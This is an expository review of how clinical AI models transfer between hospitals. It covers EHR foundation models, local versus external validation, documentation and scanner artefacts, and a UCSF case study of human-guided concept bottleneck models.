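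Papers often describe all of these as transfer, but only the first resembles the external validation of an ordinary model.

### The problem of different codes

A token is useful at a new hospital only if the hospital records the same event under the same code. Delphi-2M avoids much of this problem by using a small set of 1,258 tokens, most of them broad categories from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's international classification of diseases. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained the model on 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank research project, then tested it on the records of 1.93 million Danes without changing any parameters. However, broad categories leave out detail. In the British data, Delphi-2M predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test, HbA1c, did.

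Record systems can use different codes for the same drug. Paracetamol, for example, can have one code in American data and hundreds of billing codes in Taiwanese insurance claims (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*). A model that treats these codes as unrelated tokens has to learn about the same drug many times. Sun, Yao and colleagues translated all the codes for their own model, EHR-FM, into one shared set. They used official conversion tables where possible, then matches proposed by a large language model, then matches based on similar wording.

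Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026), in *PORTER*, tried to avoid this translation. They pretrained two models on records from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. One used a fixed list of tokens. The other, PORTER, used a language model to turn a written description of each event, such as the name of a laboratory test, into numbers. It handled measured values separately. Descriptions with similar meanings should get similar numbers, even if one of them did not appear in PORTER's pretraining data.

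The researchers then tested the effect of names alone by replacing the standardised event names with the hospital's own, while keeping the same Toronto patients and outcomes. The two sets of names had only two descriptions in common. PORTER's average AUROC fell from 0.884 to 0.848. A model pretrained directly on the hospital's own names reached 0.873, while the fixed-list model could not run with them.

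They also moved both models from a children's hospital to MIMIC, a dataset from a hospital for adults. The fixed-list model discarded 69% of the events there because it had no token for them. In probes of the frozen models, PORTER reached an average AUROC of 0.823 and the fixed-list model 0.810, while a model pretrained on MIMIC itself reached 0.848.

The small gap between the two transferred models is surprising given how much the fixed-list model discarded. Another of their experiments suggests why. When they replaced the numbers for each description with random ones, removing all information about meaning, the AUROC in Boston was still 0.812, so most of PORTER's accuracy there did not depend on what the descriptions meant. The probe was fitted to Boston patients' outcomes and could probably make up for much of what the transferred model lacked.

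Sun and colleagues found that pretraining on the written names of codes can make a model perform worse. For breast cancer, a version of EHR-FM pretrained on codes had an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.887 for one pretrained from scratch on the codes' names. The second version learned to complete each name from its first few letters or words, which is easy and teaches it little about disease. PORTER avoids this because it takes in each description as a single unit and still predicts codes during pretraining.

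### What foundation models recover at a new site

The first multi-site test of continued pretraining for this kind of model was *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2023). The model came from the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients, and the new sites were again the Toronto children's hospital and MIMIC. The researchers compared it with gradient-boosted trees trained on all the local data, averaging the AUROC over eight outcomes:

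| | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Local gradient-boosted trees | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, frozen and probed | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, continued pretraining and probed | 0.901 | 0.848 |

Only the gains after continued pretraining were statistically significant. With continued pretraining, the Stanford model needed 128 labelled patients per outcome, less than 1% of the total, to match tree-based models trained on all the local labels.

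A hospital with only 128 labelled patients could not repeat this, however, because the model had also continued its pretraining on many unlabelled local records, and the researchers used a separate, full-sized set of labelled patients to choose the probe's settings. They report that continued pretraining needed 60% to 90% less data than pretraining a local model from scratch, but it still required roughly 100,000 patients at each site. They acknowledge that some institutions lack the resources for it. The hospital's data must also be in the right format. Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, had to convert 99,884 Italian admissions to a common data standard before they could use the same Stanford model to predict length of stay.

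Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for electronic health records*, show what can happen without any local fitting. They pretrained a model on MIMIC-IV and tested it on 53,991 hospital stays at the University of Chicago:

| AUROC | Death in hospital | Long stay | Intensive care after day one | Ventilator after day one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston: frozen, with a Boston classifier | 0.902 | 0.783 | 0.795 | 0.853 |
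| Chicago: the same model and classifier | 0.878 | 0.651 | 0.529 | 0.610 |
| Chicago: fine-tuned in Boston only | 0.914 | 0.750 | 0.615 | 0.675 |
| Chicago: fine-tuned in Boston, then Chicago | 0.892 | 0.727 | 0.766 | 0.808 |

Predictions of death transferred well, but predictions of intensive care were little better than guessing. The researchers note that death is a distinct event, while admission to intensive care depends on local policy and free beds. The poor transfer seems to come more from a change in P(Y|X) than from a change in case mix. An algorithm for detecting patients unlike those in Boston flagged 48% of the Chicago stays, but even among the rest the AUROC for intensive care was only 0.556.

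The loss includes the effects of the covid-19 pandemic as well as the change of hospital, because the Boston records ended in 2019 and the Chicago records ran from March 2020 to March 2022.

Fine-tuning on about 7,000 Chicago stays recovered most of the lost performance in predicting intensive care and ventilator use, but made predictions of death and long stays slightly worse. One possible reason is that nearly all of those stays came from patients first admitted in the first five weeks of the pandemic, and those weeks were not representative of the following two years.

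The 2026 study of three health systems looks far more encouraging, but its comparison may favor the network. When Burkhart and colleagues moved their network to another institution, its average AUROC fell by only 0.025, compared with 0.079 for gradient-boosted trees. Their description of the method suggests that they fitted the network's final classifiers on each institution's own patients but transferred the trees unchanged. If so, only the network's figure reflects local adaptation, and the trees might have closed much of the gap with the same local labels.

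Two studies of Taiwanese data show more clearly what pretraining elsewhere contributes, because they keep the local training the same. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned small versions of EHR-FM on American patients to predict 11 diseases a year ahead. The average AUROC was 0.884 with no pretraining, 0.898 with Taiwanese pretraining, 0.910 with American pretraining and 0.912 with pretraining on data from both countries. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) reports a similar pattern for readmission in MIMIC-IV, with 0.625 for a model trained from scratch, 0.633 after pretraining in Taiwan and 0.637 after pretraining on MIMIC-IV itself. In these comparisons, foreign pretraining gave between half and two-thirds of the benefit of local pretraining, but local pretraining itself added at most 0.026. For death and long stays, *Bridging the EHR Divide* found that foreign pretraining still fell short of local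 pretraining.

The full EHR-FM did better still, with average AUROCs of 0.922 for American patients and 0.950 for Taiwanese ones, but its pretraining data included both populations, so these results don't measure transfer to a new site. The test of transfer used Stanford patients and six diagnoses, with between 1 and 128 positive examples of each for local training. EHR-FM outperformed the Stanford foundation model, which was trained on 2.57 million of that institution's own patients. EHR-FM was trained on about 4.6 million people, so a larger training set may sometimes help more than training on local patients.

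These accuracy figures don't show whether a model's internal features represent the same concepts at both hospitals, because a probe trained on the new hospital's data can give the same features entirely new weights.

### Should local validation replace external validation?

A good result at another hospital may matter little if most models need local adjustment anyway. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that external validation can't be a final test of safety and reliability, though researchers treat it as one. Researchers often choose test data because they are available rather than because they represent the hospitals that will use the model. The intensive care review supports this, since most of the external tests it covered used MIMIC or eICU.

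They also question whether a model should work everywhere. Many models use operational inputs, which reflect how a hospital delivers care. If a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want an explanation, because patients, treatment and data collection differ so much between these cities.

Under their proposal, each hospital would first test a model on its own past records. It would then run the model silently, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's, and fine-tune it on the data from that period. The hospital would keep testing and updating the model after it went into use. Local tests could also measure effects that depend on the staff, such as whether the predictions improve decisions or disrupt work.

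The evidence on drift supports repeated testing, but the case for routine fine-tuning is weaker. Youssef and colleagues write that even small amounts of data from a short period can help adapt a model. In Chicago, fine-tuning on five weeks of data greatly improved two predictions but made two others worse. Fine-tuning also produces a new model, so the hospital needs more patients to test it on.

Small hospitals may not have enough patients even for the first test. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 eligible patients a year and 20 of them develop the outcome. If the model's true AUROC is 0.80, the measured value could easily fall between about 0.68 and 0.92. A loss of 0.037, the average in the intensive care review, would be impossible to detect. Calibration would be just as uncertain, because even if the model's expected total of 20 cases is correct, the hospital could observe anywhere from about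 12 to 29 by chance. The hospital could combine several years of records, but this would hide the recent changes that recurring validation is meant to detect.

Someone also has to extract the records, check the outcomes and interpret the results. Independent hospitals already check their models much less often than hospitals in large systems, and requiring them to repeat the work would not give them the staff to do it.

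External validation also gives a hospital information it needs before it signs a contract or connects a model to its records. A buyer choosing among five sepsis models can't run all of them silently for six months. Results from many other hospitals would let it rule out the weakest models and see how widely each one's accuracy varies between hospitals, which no test at a single hospital can measure. Local validation is the better basis for deciding whether to switch a model on, but it is a poor substitute for external validation when choosing which model to buy.

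## Studies of documentation habits and other traces of the hospital

Local validation shows how well a model works at a hospital, but not what the model relies on there. Besides medical facts about patients, hospital records show when a doctor was worried enough to order a test, what the hospital could bill for and which template a clinic uses for its reports. Models use this information too, as version 1 of Epic's sepsis model did with antibiotic orders. A local habit that works very well as a predictor at one hospital can be misleading at another.

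### When staff order a test

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well the results of laboratory tests and the timing of doctors' orders for them predicted whether patients would be alive about three years later. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two large Boston hospitals. For each type of test, one model used the results and another used the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of that type. Both models also used age, sex and race. For 174 types of test, the results or the timing improved predictions over age, sex and race alone. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of these (68%).

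Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, for example, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high one. The patients doctors see in the middle of the night are mostly sick, so a 4 am order is a bad sign whatever the result. Early-morning tests are also much more likely to come from people already in hospital, but adjusting for this explained only part of the link between the hour and survival.

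Simply having had a test was associated with a higher risk of death for 211 of the 272 types of test in the study, and with a lower risk for 22. The 22 included cholesterol tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically order at routine check-ups.

The 68% figure probably overstates what timing would add to a working model. The researchers chose simple models that each used one type of test, so timing stood in for facts that a fuller model would already have, such as the patient's diagnoses. The figure also comes from patients who had two tests of the same type, so the models could use the time between them. When the researchers used only one test per patient, the test result was the best single predictor about as often as the timing was.

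Even so, a model can predict patient outcomes fairly well from clinicians' decisions alone. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) used only administrative data from 42.9 million admissions, including what the hospital charged for on the first day. Its models reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days, close to published results for models that use the full record. Charges show what clinicians chose to do, so some of the accuracy of full-record models may come from clinicians' judgement.

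Agniel and colleagues pooled their two hospitals and did not test transfer between them, but they warn that a model built on such habits might be useful only at those two hospitals. The hour of a blood test, for example, depends partly on a hospital's routine. Hospital staff routinely collect blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds three or four hours later, according to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. Suppose one hospital starts this routine at 6 am and takes blood at 4 am only from patients who worry a doctor, 15% of whom die. A second hospital starts its routine at 4 am, so its 4 am samples come from 100 patients who worry a doctor, of whom 15 die, and 900 others, of whom 45 die. The true risk for this group is 6%, but a model from the first hospital that relied on the hour would predict a 15% risk for all 1,000 patients.

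The same habits have misled researchers about biology. One study found that at least part of a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' glucose readings arose because staff tested sicker patients more often. The rhythm had earlier seemed to reflect how the body controls sugar.

### Missing values and billing codes

A missing value can also be informative. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in class 4 of the standard anaesthetic rating, whose severe illness constantly threatens their lives, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. Researchers who keep only patients with plentiful data therefore tend to select sicker ones. This may have affected the blood pressure study described earlier, which kept only eICU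 patients with complete data.

At the invented hospital A, doctors order a lactate test when a patient worries them, so a model can correctly treat a missing result as a sign of low risk. At another hospital, the laboratory doesn't run the test at night, so a missing result may only mean that the patient arrived at 2 am. Hospital A's model would underestimate the risk of a patient who arrived at the second hospital in shock at that hour.

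Filling in missing values does not fully remove traces of documentation habits. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a network that estimates missing blood results before a second network predicts complications. The second network still had some information about which values staff had measured.

A method for filling in missing data can fail to transfer. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) argues that developers should choose a method according to what will be possible when the model is in use. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values, is common in research but harder to run in routine care. If the developers use it but the hospital fills gaps with an average value, the hospital is in effect using a different model from the one the developers tested.

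Some evidence suggests that information about testing habits transfers badly. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* cites a 2026 preprint by Tohyama on predicting death from sepsis in MIMIC-IV and eICU. The preprint links inputs about the observation process, such as which measurements staff took, to a larger shift between the two databases.

Billing codes reflect financial incentives as well as patients' conditions. Agniel and colleagues mention research in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased new diagnoses. Suppose one hospital records depression only when it is severe, and 20% of patients with the code are readmitted within a month. A second hospital is paid to screen everyone, so its code also covers many mild cases, and only 12% of patients with the code are readmitted within a month. A model from the first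 hospital would overestimate readmissions at the second, even if the two hospitals had identical patients. The dates of codes can also mislead, because a diabetes code shows when a doctor diagnosed the disease, not when it began.

### House style in clinical notes

Written notes also contain local wording, headings and templates. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (Pradeepkumar, Chen and Sun, 2026) introduces CELM, a model that drafts a report from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The researchers used 9,922 reports from two Boston hospitals, Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's. CELM connects an existing EEG network to an existing language model through a small network, which is the only part they trained.

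They then trained one version at Brigham and tested it at Massachusetts General. They compared its reports with the real ones using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words they share, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning, so different words with similar meanings can still match. The last row below gives results for a general language model that received the patient's history but no EEG.

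| Tested at Massachusetts General | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| CELM trained at Massachusetts General | 0.557 | 0.870 |
| CELM trained at Brigham | 0.359 | 0.802 |
| General language model, no EEG | 0.304 | 0.798 |

ROUGE-1 fell by 36% after the move, while BERTScore fell by only 8%. Pradeepkumar and colleagues conclude that CELM kept much of the meaning but did not reproduce the reporting conventions of Massachusetts General.

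The last row makes this less convincing. A model that had never seen the EEG scored 0.798 for meaning, so nearly any fluent EEG report seems to get a BERTScore of about 0.8. CELM beat that model by 0.072 when trained locally but by only 0.004 when trained at Brigham. A few failed reports could have lowered the Brigham-trained model's average, and BERTScore is a crude measure of medical accuracy, so neurologists would need to compare the reports. The hospitals also differed in more than style, because the Massachusetts General data included patients from an epilepsy monitoring unit.

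The researchers also checked whether CELM was merely repeating a local template. When they gave it a different patient's EEG at Brigham, ROUGE-1 fell from 0.641 to 0.390 and BERTScore from 0.876 to 0.544. They take this as evidence that CELM relies on the EEG.

Another possible explanation is that CELM often produced no usable report. The general language model scored 0.787 for meaning at Brigham without any EEG, so a readable report with the wrong findings should score far above 0.544. If about two in five of CELM's outputs scored zero and the rest scored as well as before, both averages would fall by about 40%, which is close to what happened. In that case, the reports CELM did produce matched the real ones just as well with the wrong patient's EEG, which would also be true of a template. Scores for individual reports could settle this. Better evidence that CELM uses the EEG comes from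 an expert review, in which six clinicians and biomedical researchers rated its reports as more clinically correct than those of two other systems.

House style can also change within one hospital. Suppose doctors write "confused" only when a patient's confusion concerns them, and a model learns to treat the word as a warning. If staff copy yesterday's note into today's, the word may remain after the patient has recovered. If the hospital later adopts an AI scribe (software that drafts notes from a recording of the consultation), the drafts might mention milder confusion that doctors used to leave out. The word would then be a weaker warning even though the patients had not changed. A hospital that changes how its staff write notes should recheck any model that uses the notes.

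### The same tissue on different scanners

These effects are hard to isolate in records because researchers can't observe the same admission at two hospitals. They are easier to isolate in microscope images because a laboratory can scan the same slide twice.

To examine a tumour, a laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it purple and pink, and scans it. A pathology foundation model turns small tiles of the scan into lists of numbers, which other models use to predict the type of cancer or how long the patient will live. The stain and the scanner affect the image, so they can affect those numbers too.

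de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 tiles covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. They found that the numbers identified the medical centre more accurately than the cancer. With a model called Phikon-v2, a logistic regression named the right centre for 99.3% of tiles and the right cancer for 83%. This comparison is a little unfair, because every tile has been stained but some tiles may not contain enough tissue detail to identify the cancer.

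Their analysis of errors is more worrying. They used a simple classifier that gives each tile the most common cancer type among the most similar tiles. When it was wrong, the tiles that misled it tended to come from the same centre as the tile it was classifying. With Phikon-v2, this was true of more than 95% of the closest misleading tiles, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

de Jong and colleagues summarise the problem with a robustness index. For each tile, they find the 50 most similar tiles and count how many show the same cancer and how many come from the same centre:

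robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer / neighbours from the same centre

If 30 neighbours share the cancer and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

A later benchmark, PathoROB, leaves out neighbours that share both the cancer type and the centre, or neither. If 20 of the 50 neighbours share both, 10 share only the cancer type and 20 share only the centre, the new index is 10/(10 + 20) = 0.33. The index runs from 0 to 1, and a value above 0.5 means that cancer type counts for more than the centre.

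The training data may contribute to this reliance on the centre. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of slides, each site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A model that can identify the site can therefore predict the type of cancer without using any features of the tumour.

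Centres can also have different patients, so some of the features that identify a centre could reflect real biology. Scanning the same slide on different scanners removes this possibility. *SCORPION* (2025) describes a dataset made for this purpose, with 480 regions from 48 slides, each scanned on the same five scanners.

Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, used the same approach with far more patients. They had two slides from each of 2,875 people with bowel cancer. A British laboratory prepared and scanned one slide, and a Norwegian laboratory stained the other and scanned it on five scanners. The researchers trained models to predict survival from the output of eight foundation models, then compared the predictions for different images of the same patient's tumour.

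With six of the foundation models, two images of one tumour from different scanners or slides received the same classification 90% to 93% of the time. Agreement was about 86% with Phikon-v2 and 80% with another model, Hibou-L.

The same study shows that a model can contain a trace of the scanner without relying on it heavily. A simple classifier identified the scanner from each foundation model's internal numbers at least 98.6% of the time, even on patients from a different dataset. The classifier was least accurate with Hibou-L, whose survival predictions were the least consistent. It was almost as accurate with H-Optimus-0 as with Phikon-v2, although H-Optimus-0's predictions were much more consistent. If a classifier can identify the hospital or scanner from a model's internal numbers, that is a reason to test the model's predictions, but it does not show how much they depend on the hospital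 or scanner.

Hospitals also can't assume that the most robust model for one task will be the most robust for another. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models on three benchmarks and found that the rankings largely agreed. But those rankings are based only on the numbers the foundation models output. Henriksen and colleagues found that robustness also depended on what they predicted from such numbers. Predictions based on UNI were fairly consistent for survival but not for whether a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Hibou-L showed nearly the opposite pattern.

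### Does removing the trace help?

In pathology, removing the influence of the scanner has often improved accuracy as well as consistency. Henriksen and colleagues left the foundation models alone and changed how they trained the models that made the final predictions. They added two penalties:

total loss = prediction error + weight × (difference in tile features + difference in final score)

The first penalty grows if two scans of the same spot produce different features. The second is the squared difference between the final predictions for two scans of the same slide, so predictions of 0.3 and 0.5 add 0.04.

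For survival, the penalties raised agreement above 95% for every foundation model except Phikon-v2 and Hibou-L, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The gains were larger for predicting spread to the lymph nodes. With Virchow2, agreement rose from 83% to 97% and the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73, which suggests that scanner effects had been obscuring useful information about the tumour.

Stronger penalties improved accuracy up to a point, after which the predictions became even more consistent but less accurate. A model that gave every patient the same score would be perfectly consistent but useless. The best penalty weight ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the foundation model and the task, so a team usually needs extra data to choose it.

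Other researchers have adjusted the foundation models themselves. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* introduces SPECTRA, a method that uses tissue prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven scanners. In each training step, the model sees a tile from one image and has to find the same spot among 900 tiles from another. All 900 tiles have the same stain and scanner, so recognising the stain or scanner does not help. In simplified form, the loss for each tile is:

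loss = −ln [exp(s₁/0.07) / (exp(s₁/0.07) + exp(s₂/0.07) + …)]

Here s₁ is the similarity between the tile and its true match, and the other s values are its similarities to the wrong tiles. With one wrong tile, similarities of 0.9 for the match and 0.8 for the wrong tile give a loss of 0.21. The loss shrinks as the gap between the two similarities widens.

SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven foundation models. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.84, and Virchow2 from 0.86 to 0.91. These gains may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same index to choose which version of each adjusted model to keep. But all seven models also improved in average AUROC across 38 slide-classification tasks, which were not used in that choice.

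In the part of PathoROB that uses The Cancer Genome Atlas, however, the share of neighbouring tiles with the same cancer type fell by 0.01 to 0.03 for every model, and calibration worsened for several models. Calibration matters here because, as the SPECTRA paper notes, an earlier study found that scanning the same slides on a different scanner could shift calibration while barely changing the AUROC.

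*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar gain without these costs. Across ten models, the average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87 "with no observed trade-off". However, the SPECTRA paper notes that, as of September 2026, this study had not described its training method, so other teams could not repeat it.

A hospital may not be able to retrain a foundation model. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using control tissue in the current scan to correct for the scanner when the model is used. The hospital would not need to scan the slide twice or collect a group of local patients first.

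Results from slides are a poor guide to patient records, because a doctor's decision to order a test often contains information about the patient, while a scanner's colour balance contains none about a tumour. For 127 of the 210 types of test that Agniel and colleagues studied in pairs, a model with both results and timing beat a model with either one alone. Removing timing would therefore have made many of those models less accurate at the hospitals that supplied the data.

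### Flaw or useful local information?

Agniel and colleagues argue that the effects of care processes carry information. A 4 am order, for example, reflects a doctor's experience, examination of the patient and intuition, little of which appears elsewhere in the record. Whether a model should use that information depends on its purpose.

A doctor's orders can reveal worry about a patient. A hospital forecasting how many intensive care beds it will need tomorrow has no reason to ignore that worry if it makes the forecast more accurate, provided the hospital rechecks the model when ordering habits change. But if the model is meant to warn the same doctor, an alarm triggered by the order adds little, because the doctor is already worried. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that researchers need to show that a model contributes something new and has not just learned what clinicians are likely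 to do next.

The scanner is a clearer case, but even there, recognising the hospital could legitimately improve accuracy. If one centre treats more advanced cancers, a model that recognises its slides could correctly predict higher risks. It would be safer to give the model the local cancer rate directly, as in the odds correction described earlier, because the hospital could update the rate and the adjustment would not depend on the scanner.

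Missing data also raise a question of fairness. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that gaps can reflect unequal access to measurements, and that calibrating a model for patients with missing values does not justify leaving those values unmeasured. A model that estimates risk accurately for rarely tested patients could make it easier for a hospital to continue not testing them.

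The simplest way to measure how much a model depends on local habits is to train it with and without the suspect inputs and compare the two versions at the original hospital and at others. If including test timing raises the AUROC by 0.03 at the original hospital and lowers it by 0.03 at another, the model has learned a local habit. If it helps equally at both, doctors at the two hospitals probably order tests for similar reasons. The comparison should also cover calibration, especially among patients tested at unusual hours, because a single average can hide harm to some patients.

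A stronger test varies how the hospital records the same patient. Scanning a slide twice does this, as did the Toronto experiment described earlier, in which Guo and colleagues changed only the names of events in the records.

A hospital can also use natural changes in its own routine to test a model, without needing data from elsewhere. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the weekend, when patterns of care differ. If a model trained on weekday admissions does much worse at weekends, it may depend on weekday habits. The test is imperfect because people admitted at weekends may also be sicker.

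The same paper recommends modeling the pattern of observations explicitly, so that the model predicts when staff will take measurements as well as what will happen to the patient. This improved transfer in the paper's experiments. However, the theoretical analysis covers only small changes in how staff observe patients, which might not include moving every routine blood test from 6 am to 4 am.

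## A case study: one team building two models from clinical notes

A team can also look for local habits while building a model, provided people can read what the model has learned. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) designed a method called HACHI (Human+Agent Co-design for Healthcare Instruments) for this purpose. In 2026 they published two models built with it, one for brain injury in children and one for kidney injury after surgery. According to UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026), each model took three or four rounds of feedback and less than eight hours of the team's time, which includes reviewing results but not extracting the records.

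### How HACHI works

HACHI produces a concept bottleneck model, which predicts an outcome only from the answers to a few readable questions, such as "Does the note mention the patient having altered mental status?" The answers go into a logistic regression. If a question has weight b, a "yes" multiplies the patient's odds of the outcome by e^b.

A language model does most of the searching:

1. It lists short phrases that describe each note, and a simple regression finds the phrases that best predict the outcome.
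2. It uses those phrases and its own medical knowledge to propose a fixed number of yes/no questions. It then answers every question for every note, and the computer fits the logistic regression.
3. The program drops one question and looks for phrases that predict what the remaining questions miss. If the model already asks about loss of consciousness, for example, "blackout" adds little but "unsteady walking" might add a lot.
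4. The language model proposes replacements based on those phrases. The program keeps whichever question, old or new, gives the best AUROC on records held out from the fitting, then moves on to the next question.

After many such replacements, the clinicians and data scientists review the result on a web page that shows the questions, the language model's answers for individual notes, the patients the model got wrong and its accuracy on a held-out test set. They discuss what looks wrong, and the data scientists change the instructions, the records or the code before the next round.

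The search is based on BC-LLM, a method that *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) introduced. BC-LLM uses a statistical rule to accept or reject each new question, and nobody gives it feedback between rounds.

### Brain injury in children

Emergency doctors have to decide which children with a head injury need a CT scan, which exposes them to radiation. The team built a five-question model from emergency notes at two UCSF campuses, Oakland and Mission Bay, and revised it over four rounds:

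| Round | What the five questions asked about (weight) |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of consciousness (2.70), a brain bleed (1.74), a neurological event (1.58), a Glasgow Coma Scale score (1.23), being seizure-free (1.10) |
| 2 | Loss of consciousness (3.46), a normal Glasgow Coma Scale score and being at least 2 years old (1.50), convulsions (1.04), altered mental status (0.82), intact cranial nerves (−0.65) |
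| 3 | Loss of consciousness (4.34), a history of mild brain injury (1.41), a swelling at the back of the head (1.21), changes in vision (1.07), intact memory (−0.53) |
| 4 | Unconsciousness (1.58), altered mental status (0.73), headache (0.25), head trauma (0.08), normal gait (−0.22) |

In Round 1, some children in the brain bleed task had transferred from other hospitals that had already scanned them, so their notes contained the finding the model was supposed to predict. A doctor deciding whether to order a first scan would not have that information. The team removed the transferred children and started again. Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues (2026), who were on the team, write in *More Than "Means to an End"* that they might have caught the problem earlier if everyone had been able to see when each note was written.

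The Glasgow Coma Scale is a standard score of how alert a patient is. The Round 1 question was only whether the note mentioned a score, not whether the score was abnormal. Doctors may be more likely to record a score when a child worries them, as with the lactate orders at the invented hospital A, so the question measured a writing habit. The team told the language model to write questions about the patient instead of the note.

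This change may not have solved the problem immediately. In Round 2, a normal score in a child aged 2 or older multiplied the odds of brain injury by about 4.5, although a normal score should be reassuring. The question was now about the patient, but the answer could still be "yes" only if a doctor had recorded a score. The team also began asking the language model to predict whether each concept would raise or lower the risk, which makes such reversals easier to notice. By Round 3, the score was no longer one of the model's concepts.

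The Round 3 model had an AUROC of 0.93 at Oakland but only 0.71 at Mission Bay. It depended heavily on loss of consciousness, which multiplied the predicted odds of injury by about 77. This feature separated injured from uninjured children at Oakland but not at Mission Bay. The team attributed this difference to the patients at each campus and how children reach care there.

A little arithmetic shows how the same question can work at one campus and fail at another. For a single yes/no question:

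AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of "yes" among injured children − share of "yes" among uninjured children)

Suppose 80% of injured children and 10% of uninjured children at one campus lost consciousness. Using loss of consciousness alone to identify injured children would give an AUROC of 0.85. At another campus, family doctors send in most children who lost consciousness, even those who seem well afterwards, so the shares are 80% and 70%, and the AUROC is 0.55. "Lost consciousness" means the same thing at both campuses, but it barely helps identify injured children at the second.

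For Round 4, the team gave the two campuses equal weight. If 300 of 400 children came from one campus, each of them would count as 0.67 of a child and each child from the other campus as 2. The AUROC stayed at 0.93 at Oakland and rose to 0.80 at Mission Bay. The weight for loss of consciousness fell sharply, and a "yes" now multiplied the odds by about 5. The model also gained questions about headache, gait and head trauma, but 95% of the children had head trauma, so in practice the final model uses four questions.

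This improves how the model handles the two groups of children, but it isn't external validation, because both campuses supplied training data. The result at a third hospital could be nearer 0.71 than 0.93.

The team also compared the models at thresholds that gave a sensitivity of about 90%:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| PECARN, an established rule for children's head injuries | 94% | 56% |
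| Predictors suggested by OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors | 91% | 64% |
| HACHI, Round 1 | 91% | 48% |
| HACHI, Round 2 | 91% | 62% |
| HACHI, Round 3 | 91% | 75% |
| HACHI, Round 4 | 91% | 81% |

The steady rise in specificity is encouraging, but the advantage over PECARN is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for specificity overlap, at 55% to 88% for Round 4 and 0% to 61% for PECARN. PECARN's developers aimed to identify children at very low risk of a clinically important injury, whereas UCSF's outcome was a diagnosis code for brain injury, which can include milder cases. It would also be hard to justify not scanning a child based on a model that misses 9% of injured children.

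### Kidney injury after surgery

For the second model, an anaesthetist, a data analyst and two data scientists used the notes that anaesthetists write before general surgery. The outcome was acute kidney injury within seven days, defined by a rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The team chose ten questions because an existing model, the Kheterpal score, uses 11 inputs. It tested each version on patients from the period that supplied the training data and on patients from the following nine months:

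| AUROC | January 2016 to March 2024 | April to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| HACHI, Round 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| HACHI, Round 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HACHI, Round 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 30 predictors suggested by OpenEvidence | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Kheterpal score | 0.64 to 0.66 | 0.67 |

Round 1 produced several known risk factors, including kidney disease and diabetes, but nothing about the operation itself. The team noticed that its default instructions had covered only patient characteristics, although the type of surgery often matters more. The team changed the instructions to cover both and asked for more specific questions. The anaesthetist also suggested examples, including infection, blood transfusion, fitness and the length of the operation.

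The ten concepts in the Round 2 model included sepsis, transfusion, high-risk surgery and minimally invasive surgery. They did not include fitness or the length of the operation, which the anaesthetist had proposed, so the search did not automatically keep the anaesthetist's suggestions.

Feedback probably caused most of the jump from 0.60 to 0.70, because letting the program search longer without feedback produced no significant gain. But part of the increase came from fixing an omission in the team's instructions, and OpenEvidence's list also reached 0.70 in the first period without feedback. The later period provides stronger evidence for HACHI, because its Round 2 model scored 0.77 while OpenEvidence's list scored 0.67.

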